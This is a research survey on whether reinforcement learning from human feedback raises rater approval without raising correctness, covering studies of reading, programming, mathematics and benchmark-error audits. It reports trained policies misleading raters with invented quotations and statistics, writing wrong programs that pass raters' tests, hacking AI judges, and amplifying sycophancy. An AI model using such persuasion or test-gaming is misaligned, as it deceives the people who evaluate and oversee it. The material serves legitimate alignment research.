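An answer key or a set of tests can score any number of outputs with almost no effort, and arguments in an output's favor do not affect its score. Measuring approval takes more work because people have to judge each output. Researchers who use checkable tasks can therefore measure correctness throughout training, but they usually measure approval at only two or three stages.

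### Reading questions and programming problems

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question has four answer options, but the researchers kept only the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose between the two and write an argument for its choice. The correct answers come from the votes of three to five readers who had no time limit and never saw the policy's arguments.

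The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. Each problem has an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a fixed input and compare its output with the expected one. People working without a time limit wrote the tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Reader votes and unit tests both contain mistakes, but neither depends on how convincing or readable an answer is.

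Wen and colleagues used a different training reward in each of three runs. For one of the two reading runs, they trained a general reward model on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the other, they trained a task-specific reward model on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming run. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with the raters' judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters. The correlation between raters' judgments and actual correctness was only 0.49.

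The policies had about 7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate human-written examples, and reinforcement learning followed.

To judge the answers, the researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had initially hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, but after a practice round they dropped those who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. The remaining raters were probably more careful than typical paid labelers.

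Raters stated their confidence that an output was correct in five steps from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for accurate judgments, did not know which policy had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice. The sample had 250 questions from each dataset: 100 that both policies got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. The researchers then reweighted the judgments to represent the full dataset.

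### Higher approval without more correct answers

Approval rose in all three runs, while correctness barely changed. The raters' error rate, which counts wrong outputs they approved and correct ones they rejected, also rose.

| Task and training reward | Gain in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
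| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

The gains in approval are weaker evidence than the increases in false approval. With 250 outputs per policy, the difference between two approval rates near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, if we ignore the reweighting and treat the samples as independent. The 6.0-point gain could easily be chance, the 9.4-point gain is about two standard errors, and only the 14.3-point gain is clearly larger than the noise. False approval rates rose by 18 to 24 points, and these increases have a standard error of about 7 points because the rates are based on only about 100 questions.

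Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both policies got wrong. This rules out the harmless explanation that training fixes the easy questions and leaves errors that are harder to spot. On the reading task, where each question had only two options, it also means that both policies chose the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments.

The error rate rose for most raters, so a few unusually gullible ones could not have produced the result. On the reading questions, it rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, and in programming it rose for 90%. Raters also put no less effort into checking the policy's output after it was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds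 against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The experiment measured each policy only before and after training. Correctness may have stayed flat throughout, or it may have risen early and fallen back, in which case stopping earlier would have produced a better policy. Two measurements are also too few to determine whether false approval rises steadily with optimization or jumps early and then levels off, or to estimate either α or β.

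### How wrong outputs won approval

Before training, the policy often started arguing for one option and ended up defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On one question, about what might follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

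The trained policy's wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote, usually three to five, although the policy had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained policy's version passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the earlier version passed 58.3%, but the rater caught only the earlier version. The trained policy's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters found them hard to follow and relied more on their own tests.

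These programs show how experts and raters could share a blind spot. An expert who checked programs with a few simple tests would have made many of the same mistakes as the raters. The APPS tests caught the errors because they covered more cases, including harder ones.

The researchers also tried to detect the policy's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of its text. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. This experiment's probe did little better than chance on the policy, so it could not have replaced the tests.

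### Training on correctness itself

Wen and colleagues describe in an appendix how they repeated the training but rewarded the policy only for a correct answer or a program that passed all the tests. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval also increased much less than it had under the original rewards. In the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so the arguments were often unconvincing and many raters said they were unsure. In the programming task, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched actual correctness more closely.

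In this case, raters fail to recognize a real improvement. A developer judging only by approval would have preferred the policies trained on the flawed rewards, though these were no better at the task than before. The result also suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong outputs more persuasive.

### The dispute over the training setup

Other researchers later re-ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model. The reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they looked for the cause, they found that the trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. If A and B are correct equally often, such a policy is right about half the time regardless of the questions.

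They found that the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage length. To measure the effect, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. By this estimate, 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions could not be answered from the text the policy received. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check it against the passage.

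The critics argued that this setup left the policy little to learn except persuasion. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, both accuracy and reward rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

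In a further run, the critics kept the new model and instructions but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Changing the model or the instructions must therefore have removed the original decline, but the critics did not test which.

The re-analysis also covers only one of the three training runs, and no people judged the outputs. A policy that is right 72% of the time might still be more persuasive when it is wrong, and only human raters could show whether it is. In the programming task, the critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long for the policy's input. A limit of 384 tokens on each program may also have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. The critics did not repeat the programming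 experiment, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to know whether a policy trained on flawed supervision would learn to mislead people, without being instructed to deceive or explicitly rewarded for it. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters with little time cannot check a long article either. They added that popular training software often truncates long inputs and that many developers cannot afford to train on long texts.

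The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. The raters had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model had no access to it, so the model was a worse judge than the people it was meant to imitate. The critics added that judges without the full text in the earlier debate experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. An appendix table in the original paper does not list the passage among the reward model's inputs, but the main text describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline.

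The human judgments are not in dispute. Raters did approve more of the trained policy's wrong answers, and the answer key correctly showed that the policy's accuracy had not improved. The dispute is about the cause, and therefore about how often the same thing would happen in ordinary training. Rising reward and approval with flat quality usually point to rater error, but the same pattern appears when the policy lacks the information it needs to improve. Because a sound gold measure is flat in both cases, it does not show which cause is responsible.

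Training the same policy with the gold measure as its reward is a useful control. If correctness still does not rise, the problem lies in the policy or its inputs. Wen and colleagues cited their own such run as evidence that their training code worked. That run shows that the policy could learn something, but not that it had enough information to do well, since only about one question in eight remained answerable.

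*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same control for policies that AI judges had rewarded. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters had not become more accurate under the judge's reward. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, its accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). They concluded that the judge's reward had kept this policy from improving. They left open whether longer training on correct answers would help a smaller policy.

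### School mathematics checked in 45 seconds

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. They rewarded it only for the correct final answer, which a program compared with the known one. Paid contractors then judged solutions from three stages of training: the starting model, and the model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

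The contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each worked for at most four hours and never learned whether their judgments were right. For each problem and each version of the model, the researchers took at most one correct and one incorrect solution, so that contractors saw roughly equal numbers of both. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, including judgments of solutions from other training methods, and excluded four people whose accuracy they could not distinguish from chance.

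The policy became much better at the problems, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions grew longer as the policy began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The contractors struggled most with problems that the policy could not solve reliably.

Unlike an overoptimization study, this experiment rewarded correctness, so it shows what happens to human judgment when the policy isn't trained to please people. The result agrees with the reading-task result in the appendix of Wen and colleagues, where training on correctness produced better answers with unconvincing explanations. In programming, the same kind of training made raters better calibrated, so the effect depends on the task.

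The results also don't include an approval rate, and a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that contractors approved more incorrect solutions. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, a contractor's accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions they approved and the share of incorrect ones they rejected. If accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, for example, the error rate could have risen by 15 points on both kinds of solution, or by 30 points on only one kind.

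The contractors' task also differed slightly from the gold measure. The program checked only the final answer, but contractors were told to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a faulty step would have been counted as wrong if the final answer was correct. Such cases may have become more common as the solutions became harder to follow, which would exaggerate the decline in accuracy.

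Kirchner and colleagues wanted to train a model whose solutions people could still check. They used a smaller model, the *verifier*, to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the *prover*, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, including the sneaky ones.

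Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. However, the helpful prover remained less accurate than the policy trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively.

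To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, in a form that a verifier can check. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

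One of Kirchner and colleagues' additional experiments is closer to ordinary RLHF. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, and continued each round until the prover's accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. By then, the verifier's score was useless as a guide to correctness. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally delayed this drop in accuracy in later rounds.

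In a pilot study, the researchers showed people solutions from three of these rounds and found no significant difference between rounds in how accurately people judged them. People did become worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions from later rounds. The pilot had only ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, and the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. This pilot is the experiment most relevant to approval, but its evidence is much weaker than the main study's.

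### Sycophancy and best-of-n selection

A checkable task can also show which kind of error optimization makes more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines agreement with a user's false belief. The prompts came from factual question sets and included a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as that unused muscle turns into fat. The answer key identifies the false belief, so a response that endorses it is an error.

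For best-of-n, they derived an exact formula for the change in how often the selected response agrees with the user. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that does not. Let U be the response's position on the reward scale (0 lowest, 1 highest). Then

change in agreement rate = n · Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance over the starting policy's responses. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have high values of Uⁿ⁻¹. Suppose that 30% of responses agree and that their average position on the reward scale is 0.6. Choosing the better of two responses then raises the agreement rate to 0.3 × 2 × 0.6 = 36%. If the average position were 0.4, the rate would fall to 24%.

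For larger n, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of the change can therefore reverse as optimization becomes stronger. In an invented example, half of the responses agree with the user and each score 1. Of the responses that correct the user, 90% score 0 and 10% score 2. An agreeing response wins when the n draws include at least one agreeing response and no correction that scores 2, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ.

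| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected responses that agree | 50% | 70% | 77% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

Measuring sycophancy at only two values of n can miss a change in direction. Comparing n = 1 with n = 4 would show a large rise in sycophancy, while comparing n = 1 with n = 64 would show that it had almost disappeared.

The analysis also connects the reward to labelers' preferences. Each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response has log odds that labelers prefer the agreeing one. If the average of these log odds over all such pairs is positive, an ideal reward model fitted to those preferences gives agreeing responses a higher average score, and weak optimization makes them more common.

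The reward can favor correction on average even when labelers usually prefer agreement, so counting labelers' choices can predict the wrong direction. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction with probability 0.7, and that the rest are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Labelers then prefer the agreeing response 63% of the time, but its average log odds of winning are about −0.16, so the average reward is higher for correction.

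To see how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's belief in half of them and correct it in the other half. They scored the responses with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

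The researchers then tested whether these differences predicted the effect of selection. They had a different model answer the same prompts without instructions to agree or disagree, and selected responses by best-of-n. As n increased, the share of selected responses that agreed with the false belief rose on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on the others. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting version.

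This result is partly circular, because the same reward model sorted the prompts into two groups and selected the responses. The useful finding is that scores on one model's artificial responses predicted what happened to another model's ordinary responses. The two kinds of artificial response may also have differed in tone or length, and Shapira and colleagues say style may account for part of the measured preference.

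This experiment measures an error at several levels of optimization, which Wen and colleagues' experiment did not do. It can show that optimization makes the error more common, but not whether raters would approve it. The proxy is a reward model and no people judged the selected responses, so the false approval rate is unknown at every value of n.

### Human raters at several levels of optimization

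Full curves are easy to produce when a model replaces the raters. In a small informal experiment on competition mathematics, a classifier learned to recognize reasoning that led to correct answers, and best-of-n selected the solution that the classifier scored highest among n samples. As n increased, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. This resembles the synthetic curves of Gao and colleagues, except that the gold measure was an answer key.

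*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tracks accuracy and false approval through training, with AI models as the judges. Late in training, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. In one example, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and gave 31 instead of 41, and the stronger judge accepted the answer.

In 33 of the 42 runs, judge hacking reached the study's threshold for onset before accuracy on the training problems peaked. A model can therefore exploit the judge while still improving at the task. A rise in false approval is a reason to check correctness, but is not enough on its own to justify stopping training. It is uncertain whether the same holds for human raters, because they may catch different errors than these judges do.

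Choi and colleagues tested their forecasting formula on a policy at ten points during training. With its curvature term, the formula had smaller errors than a straight line at every point. But a reward model supplied both the training preferences and the score the formula was meant to predict, and the researchers state that the test does not validate the formula for RLHF with human evaluation.

*RLHS* (2025) used human raters in a simulated online marketplace. Participants talked to an AI assistant, decided whether to buy a product and rated their satisfaction, then rated it again after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that accounted for simulated later outcomes.

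The model trained on immediate feedback received slightly higher ratings at first, but the same participants rated it much lower once they learned the outcome. Their first ratings had therefore partly measured how good the advice sounded. The other model gave participants higher true utility, an objective measure of how well their decisions served them. The experiment compares two training methods, but it does not show how the gap between initial ratings and true quality changes as training continues.

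None of these experiments combines human approval, checkable correctness and enough levels of optimization to fit a curve. The time needed for human evaluation only partly explains this. At three minutes per judgment, rating 250 reading answers from each of five policies would take about 63 hours, less than half of the 150 hours of human evaluation in Wen and colleagues' study. Rating the same number of programs at ten minutes each would take about 208 hours.

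## When answer keys and tests are themselves wrong

Answer keys and tests can be wrong, like any other gold measure. Audits of widely used benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, have found errors in answer keys, tests that accept bad solutions and tests that reject good ones. They have also found models reaching the right answer by invalid reasoning, which comparing final answers cannot detect. Depending on the fault, the overoptimization curve may look flatter than it is, keep rising past its true peak or turn down too early.

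### Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked mathematicians to re-examine solutions that an automatic check had passed. The model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and the check compared their final answers with the answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a pass, then drew 100 passed solutions at random from each of three groups. Three people with PhDs in mathematics judged these solutions, one person per solution, without knowing which group each came from. Two AI models also judged 1,000 passed solutions from each group.

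The table shows the share of passed solutions that each judge considered wrong.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, but the rise from 28% to 35% could easily be due to chance. The groups also exclude problems the model passed on both of its first two attempts, so the share of wrong solutions among all passes was probably lower than these figures. Only one expert judged each solution, so how often two experts would have disagreed is unknown.

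The AI judges were told to fail both wrong final answers and right ones with bad reasoning, so the results do not separate the two. In one of the paper's examples, a solution to a problem about the square root of 2 lapses into unrelated words and then gives 2.414, which matches the key's √2 + 1 to three decimal places. The key is also faulty, because it lists only one value and the problem requires two.

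The AI judges' figures were between a quarter and a half of the experts', so a researcher who had used one of these judges to audit the answer check would have thought the check much more accurate than the experts did. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found that AI models, including GPT-4o, were poor at finding the faulty solutions that people had identified by reading every step. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used both an AI model and people. The model drafted a list of typical reasoning faults from 680 solutions to 170 questions, then people classified the solutions and added faults missing from the list.

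Invalid reasoning counts as an error only if true quality means a sound solution, since a developer who needs just the final number can accept a lucky guess. What counts as an error also depends on how much working the judges expect to see. Wang and colleagues counted missing steps as a fault, which partly explains why a general model with 70 billion parameters did worse on their measure than a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

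### Why harder search yields more false passes

The experts' percentages give the share of passed outputs that are wrong, not the false pass rate f, which is the share of wrong outputs that pass. Let q be the share of all solutions that are sound, and assume, as Rao and colleagues do, that every sound solution passes. Then

wrong share of passes = f(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)).

This share rises as q falls, even if f stays the same. A constant false pass rate of 10% would give roughly the observed 28% and 49% if the model's solutions were sound 20% of the time in the first group and 9% in the last. Other combinations of f and q fit equally well, so the experiment does not determine f.

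The number of attempts matters because it is evidence about q. If a model passes only once in eight attempts, it probably has little ability to solve that problem, so the pass is more likely to be false. Rao and colleagues prove that when exactly one of N attempts passes, the expected wrong share rises with N. Their simpler estimate sets the pass rate to 1/N and calculates q from it. With f at 10%, the wrong share is 11% for two attempts, 33% for four and 78% for eight. It reaches 100% at ten attempts, because false passes alone would produce one pass in ten. The experts' figures rose much more slowly.

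Repeated attempts can also produce a pass on a problem that the model cannot solve. If 5% of wrong solutions pass, eight independent attempts yield at least one pass 34% of the time, and 60 attempts yield one 95% of the time. Scores that count a problem as solved when any attempt passes are therefore especially unreliable. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found faulty reasoning in about 8% of a model's correct answers on a set of mathematics problems, but in about 30% of the correct answers that only one of 256 attempts had reached. The model scored 84.5% with 256 attempts, and the paper estimated that the score would remain above 68% without the faulty solutions.

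None of this shows that f rises during optimization. The three groups in the experiment contain different problems for the same model, and a constant f, which would only flatten the overoptimization curve, can explain the results. Wang and colleagues come closer to testing whether f rises, because they selected solutions by best-of-n and checked them by hand at several values of n. Accuracy rose according to both the answer key and the hand checks, and a gap between the two persisted throughout. Roughly constant errors would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues selected solutions with a reward model built for mathematics, not one trained on the approval of hurried raters.

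The false pass rate would rise if training taught the policy to guess answers well and invent the steps. Rao and colleagues suspect this happened when they repeatedly trained a model on solutions found with 16 attempts per problem. Its average accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. The drop is small, and they did not measure how many training solutions in each round had faulty reasoning.

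### Wrong answer keys

A wrong key rejects the correct answer, which lowers the acceptance rate s, and accepts a particular wrong one, which raises f. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) measured how common faulty questions are in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Fourteen experts re-examined 100 questions per subject, looking up the original source where they could. An estimated 6.49% of the exam's questions were faulty, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. In virology the figure was 57%, and about a third of the questions had a wrong key.

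Suppose key errors on four-option questions are unrelated to what the policy learns. Even if all the faulty questions, 6.49% of the total, had wrong keys, right answers would be marked correct about 93.5% of the time and wrong answers about 2% of the time, so the measured gain would be 91% of the true gain. If a third of the questions had wrong keys, it would be about 56%. Constant error rates like these would not move the peak, but they can still reverse close comparisons. One large model ranked 16th on all the virology questions and first on those without faults.

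Errors in an answer key do more damage on very hard exams, where few people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and according to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed to it. Before finalizing the set in April 2025, its makers asked the public to report errors and removed those that were correctly reported, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then audited the final set in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts screened each question, two independent teams proposed repairs, and in-house experts made the final decisions.

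Of the 2,500 questions, the auditors left 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The repairs also covered wording, formatting and explanations, and some of the uncertain questions may be sound, so the 73% of questions that were repaired or marked uncertain is not the share with wrong keys. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose statement or key had been faulty. Some of this increase may be circular, because the auditors used AI models' answers as one source of evidence when checking the keys.

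These results suggest that wrong answer keys on hard exams can make s fall as a policy improves, if the questions the policy learns to solve are the ones whose keys are most often wrong. The curve of s then levels off too early.

When an answer key contains errors, optimizing harder against it can produce more wrong answers. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in a training set with "0" and searched for solutions that matched. The model matched the false answer on 4.3% of the affected problems with two attempts per problem, and on 28.1% with 16 attempts. If the same key is later used to measure quality, the extra matches count as gains.

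### Tests that accept bad programs

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real problem reports from open-source projects. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. The 30 highest-scoring systems had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8%) failed the new ones.

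This figure is again the share of passes that are wrong. For the top system, we can also estimate the false pass rate, f. Its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so 16.6% of its patches were wrong but had passed the original tests. If the stronger tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct patches, 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and f was 16.6/37.8, or 44%. The false pass rate can therefore be very high even when a fairly modest share of passes are wrong.

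Stronger tests may also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where their new tests required behavior specific to the original developers' solution. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. A separate manual study classified only 100 of the rejected patches, so the 19.8% figure still depends largely on the revised tests being right.

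Bad patches pass for several reasons. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that scores were noticeably inflated when the evaluation ran only the test files that the original developers had modified. Of the patches that the researchers judged certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional, faulty changes to the program's behavior, which a test of the reported problem can easily miss.

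Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how weak tests limit the gains from repeated sampling. They had each model write at least 200 programs for each task in one set of simple programming problems, then ran the programs that passed the usual tests against a much larger hidden set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the hidden tests. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

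This result and the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which judges passed a larger share of a strong model's wrong solutions, can both hold because the two studies use different denominators. A weak model makes many more mistakes, so false passes can form a larger share of its passes even if each mistake is easier to catch.

Stroebl and colleagues penalized every wrong program that passed the tests. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because programs that pass on later attempts are more likely to be wrong.

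Weak tests have a constant error rate only if the policy keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Wen and colleagues used simple tests to reward their programming policy. If they had also used those tests as the gold measure, f would have risen with optimization and the measured curve could have kept climbing.

### Tests that reject good programs

OpenAI examined the opposite fault in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description did not mention. In one case, the tests imported a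 function by a name that the description never gave, so a correct patch that used a different name failed.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a model often failed, and amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If no correct solution to those 82 could pass except by luck, scores would stop at about 84% no matter how good the policy became. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. As with wrong keys on hard exams, s falls as the policy improves, and the curve can level off or peak too early.

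The opposite can happen if a model has seen the original solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Such memory raises the acceptance rate without making the model a better programmer.

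The audit could not reveal much about tests that accept bad patches, because it selected tasks that a model had often failed. OpenAI's later audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, the 731-task benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks. The engineers identified too little test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

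Overly strict tests also inflate the raters' measured false approval rate. If a fifth of the programs the tests reject are actually correct, raters who approve 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones will appear to have a false approval rate of 42%. A researcher who finds high false approval should therefore have experts check a sample of the programs that raters approved and the tests rejected.

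### Test results and maintainers' decisions

The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts may also reject patches that pass its tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided all acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews.

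After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not work or broke other code, so the tests had accepted bad solutions. They rejected others for style and readability, which are not test errors if true quality means working code, but the tests measure only part of quality if it means code that a project can use.

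The gap grew by 9.6 points a year across successive models, which would fit a rising false pass rate. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the gap grew by 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. METR also compared different models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than one policy under increasing optimization.

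The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR counted correct patches that tests had rejected. A patch for a task with overly strict tests may also be wrong for other reasons. With so few issues in METR's sample, the true share with a wrongly rejected patch could be anywhere up to about 19%.

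### Formal proof checking

Formal proofs remove most of these faults. The author writes the statement and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes ordinary tests as less comprehensive than proof checkers because tests run a program only on selected inputs. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as a verifier with no false passes. A checker may fail to finish on a correct proof within its time limit, but the policy can submit another proof.

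When f is zero, no passing answer is wrong, however rarely the policy succeeds. A proof found on the thousandth attempt is as reliable as one found on the first, because invalid reasoning cannot pass.

The formal statement may still not match the question that someone asked. Wang and colleagues call translating ordinary mathematical statements into formal ones a significant challenge, and a correct proof does not show that the translation was right. Suppose that a formal version accidentally imposes two conditions that no number can meet together. Any conclusion then follows from them, so the checker will accept a short proof that doesn't answer the original question, and its false pass rate is above zero when measured against that question rather than the formal statement.

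How wrong statements affect the curve depends on who writes them. If people write the statements before training and a few are wrong, false passes occur only on those tasks. If the policy writes its own, and training rewards any accepted proof, it can learn to choose statements that are easier to prove than the original question. The false pass rate would then rise with optimization. Setting the statements in advance prevents this. Experts can review them carefully because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

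Raters will normally read an explanation in ordinary language, while the program checks the formal proof. An experiment on approval therefore also needs to check that the two contain the same argument. Otherwise, the raters' approval and the gold measure will apply to different arguments.

### Tasks without an answer key

Even a perfect checker can score only some of what people ask AI models to do. It can't score career advice, a judgment about which research direction is promising, or the balance of a long report. Even in programming, some goals are hard to score automatically, and METR (2025) gives documentation quality as an example.

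A curve fitted to mathematics or programming therefore gives no direct estimate of α or β for these tasks. Both depend on how the reward model fails and which errors raters miss, which can differ greatly between tasks. It is also unclear whether α and β would be higher or lower here. Raters may be easier to mislead because they cannot run advice to see whether it works, but more of a report's quality, such as clear organization, may be visible to any reader.

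Checkable tasks can still show whether raters are exploitable at all, which partly answers this objection. One well-controlled case is enough to refute the claim that ordinary optimization leaves raters' errors unchanged, and Wen and colleagues provided one when they measured a rise in false approval. Some of their policy's methods, such as inventing quotations and statistics, would work just as well in a report or in advice.

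However, the argument supports only that conclusion. A 20-point increase in false approval on reading questions does not predict how large the increase would be for medical advice. Finding no increase would be even less informative, because raters who can test a program may resist errors they would accept in an essay.

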